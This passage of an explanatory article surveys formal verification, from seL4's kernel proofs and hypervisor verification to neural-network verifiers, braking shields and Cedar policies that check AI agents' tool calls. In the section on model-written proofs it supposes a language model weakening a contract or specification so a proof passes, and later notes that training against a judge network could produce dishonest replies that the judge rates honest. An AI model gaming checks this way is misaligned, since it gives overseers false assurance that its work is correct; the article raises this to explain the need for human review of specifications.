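        Remove(t, &ready[t->priority]);   /* leave the old queue */
        Insert(t, &ready[new]);           /* join the new one */
    }
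    t->priority = new;
}
```

If a programmer moves the last line to the top, the function tries to remove the thread from the queue for its new priority, which doesn't contain it, and the old queue may still point to the thread. In the specification, the thread has moved from the old queue to the new one. R therefore no longer holds after the step, so nobody can complete the proof.

The correct version relies on the invariant that every thread marked as queued is in the queue for its priority. The team had to prove that every kernel operation preserves this invariant, including those unrelated to scheduling, because a stray pointer write anywhere could damage a queue. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, which took 80% of the effort in the proof linking the two specifications.

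Some of the invariants justify shortcuts in the code. Before seL4 reuses a block of memory, it must check that nothing still refers to the objects in it. Searching the whole system would be slow, so the kernel does one quick pointer comparison instead. A chain of invariants shows that if this local test succeeds, no reference exists anywhere.

If its assumptions hold, the proof also shows that the kernel never crashes, never uses a null pointer and always returns from a call. This is true even if the programs running on the kernel deliberately attack it, because the model puts no limits on their behavior.

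### Half a working day per line

| Part | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | 4 person-months |
| Haskell prototype | 5,700 lines | 2 person-years |
| C code | 8,700 lines | 2 person-months |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 110,000 lines | 8 person-years |
| Proof from executable specification to C | 55,000 lines | Under 3 person-years |
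| Proof tools, libraries and a formal model of C | Not counted separately | 9 person-years |

The whole proof came to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, or roughly half a working day for each of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, that is about $460 per line of C. Klein and colleagues compared the cost with an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for a high level of security certification, which they said gives far less assurance. They expected a second kernel of this kind to need only six person-years of proof, because the tools and methods now existed.

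Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, students had used the kernel in several projects and engineers had started to adapt it to x86 processors. This work exposed 16 defects, and the proof exposed another 144. The first 16 came from ordinary use, so planned tests might have found more.

Many of the 144 bugs were simple mistakes, such as typing errors or a misread specification, but some could crash the kernel or create a security hole. In one, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one part of the code tested for zero instead. None was a flaw in an algorithm, because those had already been removed during the earlier proof. That proof had led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half of them because of bugs.

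The team also restricted its code to make the proof easier. The C code contains no `goto` statements, no calls through function pointers and no pointers to local variables. The kernel runs on one processor with interrupts disabled, except at a few chosen points, so almost nothing can interrupt an operation. These limits slowed the kernel only slightly. Sending a message took 224 processor cycles, against 206 for hand-written assembly code in a comparable kernel. The proof didn't yet cover the fast message-sending code in 2009, but the team verified it later.

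### What the proof takes for granted

| Assumption in 2009 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The compiler translates the C code correctly | Removed for a 32-bit Arm configuration |
| The hand-written assembly code is correct | Remains |
| The 1,200 lines of boot code set the kernel up properly | Remains |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | Remains |
| The hardware works as described | Remains |

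Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, explained how they removed the need to trust the compiler. An automatic tool uses theorem provers to prove that the compiled kernel refines the meaning of the C code. Compilers do make mistakes, and the 2026 release of seL4 corrects a case in which the compiler GCC 14.2 mistranslated one of seL4's calls on RISC-V processors.

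The same release fixed a crash in code that the proof had assumed was correct. A program could keep a capability, a token granting access to an object, for memory that was no longer mapped. If the program then requested a cache operation on that memory, the kernel didn't check the mapping, and the processor raised a fault that crashed the system. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) rates the defect as critical. The defect affected all earlier versions for 32-bit Arm with the hypervisor extensions off, including verified ones.

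Only code within the proof is free of fixes for implementation bugs, although Klein and colleagues wrote in 2009 that such fixes don't occur in a verified kernel. For the next release, 17.0.0, the developers audited the code that the proofs don't cover in verified configurations. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues.

The seL4 proof also doesn't rule out a device overwriting the kernel through direct memory access, because no verified version accounts for the hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*.

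The proof also does not cover the drivers themselves. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Michal Podhradsky of the company Galois describes verifying an existing Ethernet driver for a deployed system. His team had to write stubs for seL4's calls and build a model of the device from a datasheet. Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney notes that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete, so his group derives its models from the device's hardware design.

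### Security, timing and several processors

A specification can be precise and still allow something its users don't want. Klein and colleagues addressed part of this problem by proving that seL4's specification has two security properties, which carry over to the code. The properties are integrity, which means that a program can't change data without authority, and confidentiality, which means that it can't learn information without authority. By 2026 the developers had proved both for versions of seL4 on 32-bit Arm, 64-bit Arm and RISC-V processors. The x86 version has only the proof of functional correctness.

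These proofs don't cover how long a kernel call takes, which matters if a machine must react within a deadline. Researchers first calculated a worst case for seL4 in 2011, but *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026) calls that result "completely meaningless" because the kernel has changed so much since. The paper's new analysis covers the whole RISC-V kernel and gives a worst case of about 21 million processor cycles. This figure is a rough estimate because the analysis still uses placeholder values, such as ten passes for every loop. The team expects to have proven instruction timings in early 2027.

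Trustworthy Systems, the UNSW Sydney group that works on this analysis, is also trying to prove that programs can't pass secrets to each other through timing, for example by changing how long another program's memory accesses take.

Verification for several processors is also unfinished. One existing design uses a single lock so that only one processor runs kernel code at a time, but Guangtao Zhu's measurements for the 2026 summit show that this can add around 50% overhead to important operations. His alternative runs a separate kernel on each processor. Lewis (2024) presented plans to verify such a design while reusing as much of the existing proof as possible.

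### Verifying hypervisors at Microsoft and Amazon

A hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them isolated from each other. From 2007 to 2010, researchers from Microsoft and the Verisoft XT project verified parts of Hyper-V, Microsoft's commercial hypervisor. They used VCC, a verifier for concurrent C code described in *VCC* (Cohen, Dahlweid and colleagues, 2009). Engineers annotate each data type with an invariant and each function with a contract, which states what must be true before a call and what the function guarantees afterwards. VCC then tries to prove automatically that the code satisfies these annotations.

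Some of Hyper-V's invariants relate the states before and after a step, because another processor may change shared data between any two steps. For example, an invariant might require that a version counter never decrease. Each processor can rely on such an invariant without knowing what the others are doing.

The project didn't produce a proof of the whole hypervisor. Cohen, Paul and Schmaltz wrote in *Theory of Multi Core Hypervisor Verification* that by 2010 the team had verified crucial and difficult portions of the code but was far from having an overall theory, even on paper, of why a hypervisor on several processors is correct. Without such a theory, proofs about separate functions don't together guarantee that virtual machines stay isolated.

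Hyper-V was a harder target than seL4. Reid gives its size as 100,000 lines of C and 5,000 of assembly, while Microsoft's *VCC* gives about 60,000 lines in total. By either count it was several times larger than seL4, and its programmers hadn't written it with verification in mind.

One way to deal with the problem of size is to separate out a small core that enforces isolation and prove only that core correct. *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* does this with KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, by dividing it into a small core and a set of services that the proof doesn't assume are correct.

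Amazon's engineers have long modelled the designs of distributed services in TLA+, a mathematical language for describing a system's states and steps. They have also run CBMC on low-level C code. Suppose a storage service should confirm that it has saved a file only after two of its three servers have a copy. A TLA+ model can show that, under this design, losing one server never loses a confirmed file. That result holds for the design even if the code mistakenly sends the confirmation after one copy. CBMC could find a write past the end of a buffer in the same code, but that check wouldn't show whether the design was safe. A refinement proof such as seL4's shows that the code follows the design.

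Amazon Web Services (AWS) now has a proof of this kind for the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component of its hypervisor that keeps customers' virtual machines apart. It controls the tables that determine which memory each machine can reach. AWS announced the engine in 2025 and has since made it available on all servers with its Graviton5 processor. Unlike Microsoft with Hyper-V, AWS designed the component for verification from the start and wrote it in Rust.

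AWS (2026) claims to have proved memory safety, functional correctness, confidentiality, integrity and the absence of run-time errors for its Nitro Isolation Engine. The models and proofs grew from about 260,000 lines in the 2025 announcement, *Nitro Isolation Engine*, to 330,000 in 2026. The article *Isabelle/HOL* explains that much of this describes the processor, the Rust code and the desired security properties. A mistake in one of those descriptions could make a valid proof irrelevant to the real machine. AWS also tests the component and checks it with Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust.

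### When the code changes

When a verified kernel changes, people may have to repair its proof by hand, whereas a driver's developer can rerun a model checker overnight after a change. Klein and colleagues recorded how much work these repairs took during seL4's development.

| Change | Effect on the code | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation | Small, with no visible change in behaviour | Low, roughly in proportion to the change |
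| A new call that combines existing calls | One day's work | Less than a person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 12% of the Haskell code changed and 37% more added | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use capabilities for replying to messages | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The last row shows that lines of code are a poor guide to the effort required. Before this change, seL4 had created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and many invariants relied on this. The kernel created the new kind of capability during a message and deleted it after one use, so the team had to prove the conditions again for many new paths through the code. Where the conditions did not hold, the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

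seL4's proof has grown with the kernel, from 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications by 2014 to more than a million lines of proof by 2024. The kernel's largest new feature lets critical and less critical programs share a processor under strict time budgets. Researchers published the design in 2018, but Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, didn't finish the proof for RISC-V until 2026. Meanwhile, users who needed the feature had to run an unverified version.

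### Proofs written by language models

Language models could reduce this cost, and the risk is smaller than when they judge an analyser's alarms, because Isabelle rejects a wrong proof.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small model called AutoReal-Prover to write seL4 proofs. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a general model for writing code. Before training it, they had it explain why each step in existing proofs worked, given a record of what the step changed. This gave them about 200,000 examples, none from the theorems they used for testing. In each test, AutoReal-Prover received a theorem with the relevant definitions and earlier results, and wrote the whole proof in one attempt, without feedback from Isabelle.

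AutoReal-Prover proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems (51.67%). The best earlier result was 27.06%, but GPT-4 achieved it on a different set of 340 seL4 theorems, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. AutoReal-Prover also proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three security projects outside seL4. It has only 7 billion parameters, so a company can run it on its own machines. Larger models might do better with the same training.

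General ability may not be enough without such training. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a trial in which two reasoning models attempted a typical seL4 theorem. Both identified it as coming from seL4, but neither could correctly use a proof command that the seL4 team had developed for its own proofs, even after several rounds of error messages from Isabelle. The trial used only one theorem, so it doesn't measure a success rate.

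Proving half the theorems doesn't halve the work. The model may succeed mainly on the shorter proofs, and the test gave it statements that people had already written. Much of the work on seL4 went into invariants, which someone has to discover before anyone can prove them. The seL4 proofs have been public since 2014, so the original model may have seen some of the test proofs before Zhang and colleagues trained it further. The results are more relevant to maintaining a large existing proof, where a model can learn from thousands of similar steps, than to verifying a new kernel.

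The greater danger is a weak specification. If an engineer gave a language model only seL4's abstract specification and asked for a scheduler with a proof, the model could write one line that always chooses the idle thread. Isabelle would accept the proof because the specification allows that choice, but the computer would never run a program. The same can happen in Dafny and Verus, where programmers write contracts beside the code and a solver looks for the proof. A model that writes both the contract and the code can make a failed check pass by weakening the contract.

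People therefore still have to read the specification, even if they never read the proof. John Hatcliff's group at Kansas State University is developing agents that write contracts, code and tests in HAMR, a set of tools for building systems on seL4. At set points in the workflow, people review the design and confirm that the stated properties are the ones they want.

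## Verifying a neural network

A neural network is a program too, but training determines most of what it does. It consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function. One widely used function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights, also called parameters, until the outputs fit a set of examples.

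A network makes no calls to kernel functions that a rule could follow, so a specification has to describe its inputs and outputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define the question like this, where f is the network, X is a set of inputs and ψ is a property:

For every x in X, does ψ(f(x)) hold?

The set X has the same role as SDV's harness, which determined what the rest of Windows could send to the driver. A verifier tries to find a counterexample in X or to prove that there isn't one.

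### Local robustness

Changes to an image too slight for a person to notice can make a network classify it differently, so researchers most often try to prove local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x if it predicts the same class for every input within distance ε of x. For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single colour value.

Testing can't establish this even when ε is tiny. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If each number may stay the same or move up or down by one step on a scale from 0 to 255, there are roughly 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images to try.

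Robustness is much weaker than correct behaviour. If a network misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and does the same for every nearby image, it is robust at that image. A network that labels every image "cat" is robust everywhere. A proof of robustness also covers only the images within ε of one image, and a photograph of the same sign from another angle differs by far more than that.

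Training a network to be provably robust can make it less accurate. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give figures for image classifiers that Kaulen trained to be provably robust. One classified 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness for 66.0% of the images when each colour value could change by up to two steps. A classifier of the same design, trained for changes of up to eight steps, was right on 57.2% and provably robust on 35.5%. Like the restrictions on eBPF programs, this kind of training makes the check easier but somewhat limits what the program can do.

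### A lost correlation and a case split

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates a lowest and highest possible value for each quantity in turn. The table compares its results with those from considering two cases separately.

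| Quantity | All inputs together | Only x₁ ≥ x₂ | Only x₁ < x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 |
| x₂ − x₁ | −1 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| y | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Applied to all the inputs at once, the method finds only that y is at most 2, so it can't prove the property. For y to reach 2, x₁ would have to exceed x₂ by 1 while x₂ exceeded x₁ by 1. The intervals allow this because they leave out the fact that one difference is the negative of the other. Splitting the inputs by the sign of x₁ − x₂ rules this out. In both cases y is at most 1, which proves the property.

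SLAM's false alarm about the lock taken only when x > 0 also came from a lost connection between two tests, and CEGAR fixed it with a similar case split.

A verifier can sometimes preserve the connection without splitting. A method called CROWN bounds each neuron with a linear formula instead of a pair of numbers. If d stands for x₁ − x₂, which lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(d) is at most (d + 1)/2 and ReLU(−d) is at most (1 − d)/2. Adding the two formulas cancels d and gives y ≤ 1.

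The linear formulas are still approximate. At d = 0, each gives ½ where the true value is 0. Such errors can build up from layer to layer, and they build up much faster with intervals. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with intervals in networks that had 256 neurons per layer. The final lower bounds barely changed with two layers, but they moved by as much as 5.6 with four layers and 792 with six. With an error of 792, a verifier could prove almost nothing useful about the output.

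### Complete and incomplete methods

Interval bounds and CROWN are incomplete methods. They can prove the property, but when their bounds are too loose they return "unknown", even if the property is true. A complete method always reaches the right answer given enough time. The usual one is branch and bound, which calculates bounds, splits the problem into cases if the bounds are too loose, and repeats the process for each case.

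For an ordinary ReLU network, this process must end. Each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, and once the verifier has fixed that choice for every neuron, the network is a linear function that standard algorithms can handle. No complete method exists for arbitrary C programs, because verifying them is undecidable. But a ReLU network with n neurons can still require up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

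Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Someone who knows which neurons are active can confirm a counterexample quickly, but no known algorithm quickly finds the right set of active neurons for every network. A fast algorithm for this problem would also solve thousands of other problems that look equally hard.

The reason is that a network can encode a logical puzzle. Let a, b and c each be 0 for false or 1 for true. The expression

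1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 if all are false. A network can calculate this for each condition in a long list and add up the results, with extra neurons to exclude inputs between 0 and 1. To determine whether the total can equal the number of conditions, a verifier must determine whether some assignment satisfies them all. CBMC's satisfiability solver faces the same problem.

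This result concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be easier than networks built as puzzles.

### Reluplex and aircraft collisions

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single inner layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues tested their program, Reluplex, on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. The prototype had 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Each network took five numbers describing the two aircraft as input and produced one of five pieces of advice, such as to turn or to continue because there was no conflict.

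Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints. It treats a neuron's values before and after the ReLU as two variables and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs the violations one at a time and considers a neuron's two cases separately only if the repairs fail. Many neurons never need this, which makes the search much smaller.

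Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never report this when it is close and on a collision course. They also proved robustness to small changes in certain inputs. The checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

The 2026 competition repeated ten of the original properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. Three tools settled all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per check, proving 139 and finding violations in the other 47. One of the tools, PyRAT, proved each of the first 45 checks in under three seconds. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement.

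These properties resemble driver rules more than local robustness does, because they state what the program must do in a class of situations. A counterexample describes a specific encounter between two aircraft that an engineer can examine.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 checks in the main part of the competition, proving 1,982 properties and finding 1,182 violations. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and examines many cases at once on a graphics processor. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 checks. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and the organisers found no wrong answers in its results.

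The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice suits the situation | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Database and video-streaming tools | 33,000 to 37 million | Errors stay within limits, or a larger input gives a larger output | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | The predicted settings nearly respect the grid's limits | 62 | 6 | 1 |
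| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Robustness to changed pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Robustness to changed pixels | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Robustness to changed pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | Rewording doesn't change the class | 418 | 662 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, because difficulty also depends on the type of network and how many inputs can vary. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its 18 properties allow only a single pixel to change. The verifier failed to settle many more checks on vision transformers than on VGG-16, although the transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller.

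Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong, because the verdict was incorrect or the tool didn't supply a valid counterexample. Agate, an early version with a bug in the code that outputs counterexamples, had 955 such answers. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94, most of them on the sentence classifiers. α,β-CROWN had one, on a set in which the designers hid counterexamples that ordinary searches miss.

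These counts may leave out some wrong proofs. The organisers usually don't know the correct answer to a check, so they reject a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 robustness properties of the vision transformers, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. But the designers of that set had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so the competition was unlikely to expose a wrong proof. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets, and its result on this one needs independent confirmation.

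Even a valid proof may not apply exactly to the network in use. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the software and hardware. An output very close to a limit may satisfy the property on one machine and violate it on another. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to supply proofs that another program can check, as BCF does for eBPF programs. This would expose errors in a verifier's reasoning, but a proof that assumes exact arithmetic would still not account for rounding.

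### Transformers and language models

Current language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to relate each part of their input to the others. The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier. AutoReal-Prover, the small language model that wrote seL4 proofs, has 7 billion parameters, about 90,000 times as many as these vision transformers. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models the researchers tried with KNighter, has 671 billion, nearly 5,000 times as many as VGG-16.

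Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculated bounds for a network with a single inner layer of 262,144 neurons. Its weights took up about 4 gigabytes, but the calculation needed almost 27. When they divided the work between two processors, each needed half the memory. More processors can therefore hold a larger network, but the number of cases still grows exponentially.

Attention is another obstacle because it multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose q and k each lie between 0 and 1. Their product is at most q and also at most k, so a verifier can use either as a linear upper bound. If q = 1 and k = 0, the product is 0, but the bound q gives 1. The smaller of q and k would be a better bound, but it isn't a linear formula. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, rewrite such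 expressions with a ReLU. In this example,

min(q, k) = q − ReLU(q − k)

The verifier can then use existing methods for finding good linear bounds on a ReLU.

Liu and colleagues tried this on 1,400 robustness checks of ten models that classify text as positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a small language model. For most checks, the new method gave tighter bounds than the previous best method but took longer. They say transformer verification is at "a very early stage".

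*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), which has 124 million parameters. A language model converts each word or part of a word, called a token, into a list of numbers and predicts the next token. The paper's method checks whether GPT-2 predicts the same next token when those numbers change slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, it certified that the prediction would stay the same for 20 of 50 sampled inputs.

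This result is not a strict proof. The method multiplies its estimate of the possible error by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 certified 54% of the inputs, but tests showed that some of the certificates were wrong. A factor of 2 eliminated those, but tests can't show that it is always enough.

Even a strict proof of this property would reveal little about what GPT-2 writes. Most lists of numbers close to a word's list don't represent any word, and a synonym's list may be much further away. The property also covers only one prediction, but a reply of several hundred words takes hundreds of predictions, each depending on the tokens before it.

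### Properties without a formula

The properties of ACAS Xu are easy to state because its inputs are physical quantities and it has only five possible outputs. Users want a language model to be honest and harmless whatever they type, but no known formula expresses either property for open-ended text. Honesty depends on facts about the world and on the evidence available to the model. Whether a reply is harmful can depend on who reads it, since the same information about a drug overdose could help a nurse or a poisoner.

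People couldn't list all of a language model's acceptable replies. GPT-2, for example, chooses from 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different passages of 100 tokens. Faster verifiers wouldn't solve this problem, because someone has to specify the property before a verifier can check it.

One possible solution is to train a second network to judge the replies and then verify the two networks together. The competition includes a similar arrangement for images, in which one network generates a picture of a road with a car at a requested distance and another estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks whether the estimate is close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 checks, proving eight and finding violations in 12.

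A proof here shows that the second network's estimate is close to the requested distance, but not that the car in the picture is at that distance, so it doesn't rule out errors in the estimate. A trained judge of honesty would have the same weakness, and training a language model to satisfy that judge could teach it to write dishonest replies that the judge rates as honest.

Supporters of verification can reply that engineers don't need a formula for honesty to state narrower properties, such as those of the sentence classifiers in the competition. One classifier recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can disclose that it is one. Another deals with requests for medical advice. Such a classifier can filter the inputs to a larger model.

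To define the property, the designers took a sentence and generated variants with the same meaning by changing letters or words, or by asking a language model to rephrase it. Another network converted each variant into 30 numbers. The designers then found the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all the variants and required the classifier to give every point in the box the same class.

Like a stub for a kernel function, the box can include too much or too little. It may include points that no sentence produces, or that belong to sentences with a different meaning, so some of the 662 violations that α,β-CROWN found may be false alarms. It may also leave out a rewording that the designers didn't generate, so the classifier could fail on a real question despite the proof. The proofs also don't cover the network that converts sentences into numbers.

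Narrow properties can still be valuable, as SDV's rules were. But each of those rules described a misuse of the kernel that experts already understood. For language models, it is much less clear which narrow properties would prevent serious harm.

Some useful properties are easy to state precisely but hard to prove because they cover so many inputs. To prove that a model never reveals a particular password, for example, a verifier would have to consider every possible prompt. A short program outside the model could instead check each reply and block any that contains the password. Engineers can verify that program without analysing the network.

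## Proofs about the software around a learned system

Engineers can treat networks that drive cars or issue refunds the same way as the language model with the password. They verify the ordinary code that limits what the network's outputs can do, without verifying the network itself.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) recommended specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of the network inside it. A formal definition of "recognises a pedestrian" may be impossible to write, but a requirement that a car keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to write and doesn't refer to the network.

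### A shield for a car's brakes

A run-time shield is a program that checks each action a learned controller proposes and substitutes a safe one if necessary. Suppose a network sets a car's acceleration every half second, and there is a stationary object in the road ahead. Full braking slows the car by 5 metres per second every second, so from a speed of v m/s it needs v²/10 metres to stop, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s (72 km/h).

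The shield allows an action only if, half a second later, the gap to the object will still be at least the stopping distance. One cycle works like this:

1. The sensors report a speed of 20 m/s and a gap of 52 metres.
2. The network proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s².
3. The shield calculates that the car would travel 10.25 metres and reach 21 m/s. The gap would be 41.75 metres, but the car would need 44.1 metres to stop.
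4. The shield discards the proposal and brakes fully.
5. Half a second later, the cycle starts again with new measurements.

| Proposed action | Speed afterwards | Gap afterwards | Stopping distance afterwards | Shield's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 21 m/s | 41.75 m | 44.1 m | Brakes fully instead |
| Hold the speed | 20 m/s | 42 m | 40 m | Allows it |
| Brake fully | 17.5 m/s | 42.6 m | 30.6 m | Allows it |

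The proof uses an invariant: the gap is never smaller than the stopping distance. If this is true at the start and the shield allows an action, its own check ensures that the invariant still holds afterwards. If the shield brakes instead, the car travels vT − bT²/2 metres in time T, where b is the braking rate. The new stopping distance is

(v − bT)²/2b = v²/2b − (vT − bT²/2)

so the stopping distance shrinks by exactly as much as the gap, and the invariant holds again. The proof works for any proposal, even a random or malicious one, so the size of the network makes no difference.

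The proof depends on assumptions about the sensors and the road. If the sensor reports 40 metres when the true gap is 35, the shield brakes too late and the car hits the object at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). On a wet road that allows braking of only 3 m/s², a car with a true gap of 40 metres hits the object at nearly 13 m/s (46 km/h). The proof also assumes that the object stays still and that the brakes respond at once. If the car uses a second network to find objects in camera images, the proof assumes that this network never misses one.

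An engineer can choose more cautious assumptions, such as a sensor error of 5 metres and wet roads, but the shield then requires a gap of about 72 metres instead of 40 metres at 20 m/s. On a dry road, the car will often brake unnecessarily, much as an overly permissive stub made SDV report violations that couldn't occur. The shield also prevents only one kind of accident, since another car may hit this one from behind when it brakes.

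*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes an algorithm that builds a shield from a formal rule and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings. In the paper's tests on agents that learn by trial and error, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones. According to the paper, the method's main drawback is that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe.

State explosion is a problem here too. Ten vehicles with 100 possible positions each can be arranged in 10²⁰ ways, and a shield computed in advance has to cover them all. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes using the time between two decisions to calculate which actions will be safe at the next one.

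### Policies for AI agents

An AI agent based on a language model acts by calling tools, such as a function that issues a refund. The model only writes the request, and another program carries it out. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted and check each request before it is carried out. AWS's AgentCore service puts a gateway between the agent and its tools, and the gateway blocks every request that no policy allows. AWS released the policy feature for general use in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

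Engineers write these policies in Cedar, an open-source language for rules about who may do what. Here is a simplified example:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { context.amount < 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when { context.orderAgeDays > 90 };
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does.

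| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $200 on a 10-day-old order | Allow | The `permit` rule applies |
| Refund $200 on a 120-day-old order | Deny | The `forbid` rule applies |
| Refund $600 on a 10-day-old order | Deny | No `permit` rule applies |
| Delete a customer's account | Deny | No `permit` rule applies |

Cedar's developers modelled the language in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved important properties of its design (*Cedar*, 2024). These proofs cover the model, but the engine that makes the decisions is a separate Rust program and needs other evidence, such as tests that its answers match the model's. The seL4 proof, by contrast, extends to the kernel's C code.

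Even a correct engine can allow a request that the policy's writer meant to forbid. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error. If a request for a $200 refund doesn't include the age of the order, the `forbid` rule causes an error because it needs that value. Cedar then ignores the `forbid` rule, and the `permit` rule allows the refund. A separate validator helps prevent such errors by checking the policy against a schema before the policy is used. According to *AutoCedar* (2026), the schema defines the types, attributes and actions that policies may refer to.

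A second tool, Cedar Analysis, examines what a policy allows across all possible requests. To compare two versions, it translates both into logical formulas, and a solver searches for a request that only one version allows. One of AWS's examples is a rule that gives a discount on orders of at least 50 items. The old version excludes limited-edition products, while the new one excludes them only in orders of more than 200. If q is the quantity and L means "limited edition", the newly allowed orders are those for which

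q ≥ 50 and L and q ≤ 200

An order for 73 limited-edition items satisfies this formula. The edit made the policy more permissive, even though it added a condition and looked stricter. If the solver proves that neither version allows a request the other denies, the two versions are equivalent. The tool can also find a rule that never applies, such as one for customers who are both "Gold" and "Platinum", or a `forbid` rule that completely cancels a `permit` rule.

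These questions are decidable because Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, whereas the same questions about C programs are undecidable. The lack of state also limits what a policy can prevent. An agent that issues ten refunds of $400 pays out $4,000, and the policy above allows each one. A SLIC rule could record earlier calls, but Cedar evaluates each request separately. Another program could add up the day's refunds and include the total in each request, but the limit would then depend on that program too.

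The analysis can't show whether a policy matches its author's intentions. AWS lets administrators describe a policy in ordinary language, and a language model translates the description into Cedar. If the model writes 5,000 instead of 500, the rule is neither contradictory nor always true, so these checks would not reject it.

Neither the proofs about Cedar nor the analysis of a policy can show that a permitted action is harmless. A request to issue a $400 refund may be identical whether the customer's parcel never arrived or the customer is a fraudster. In June 2026 AWS added separate guardrails that examine the content of tool calls and their results for signs of an attack or a leak of sensitive data. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes them as helping to detect and block attacks, which is a weaker assurance than a proof.

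### Proposals for guaranteed safety

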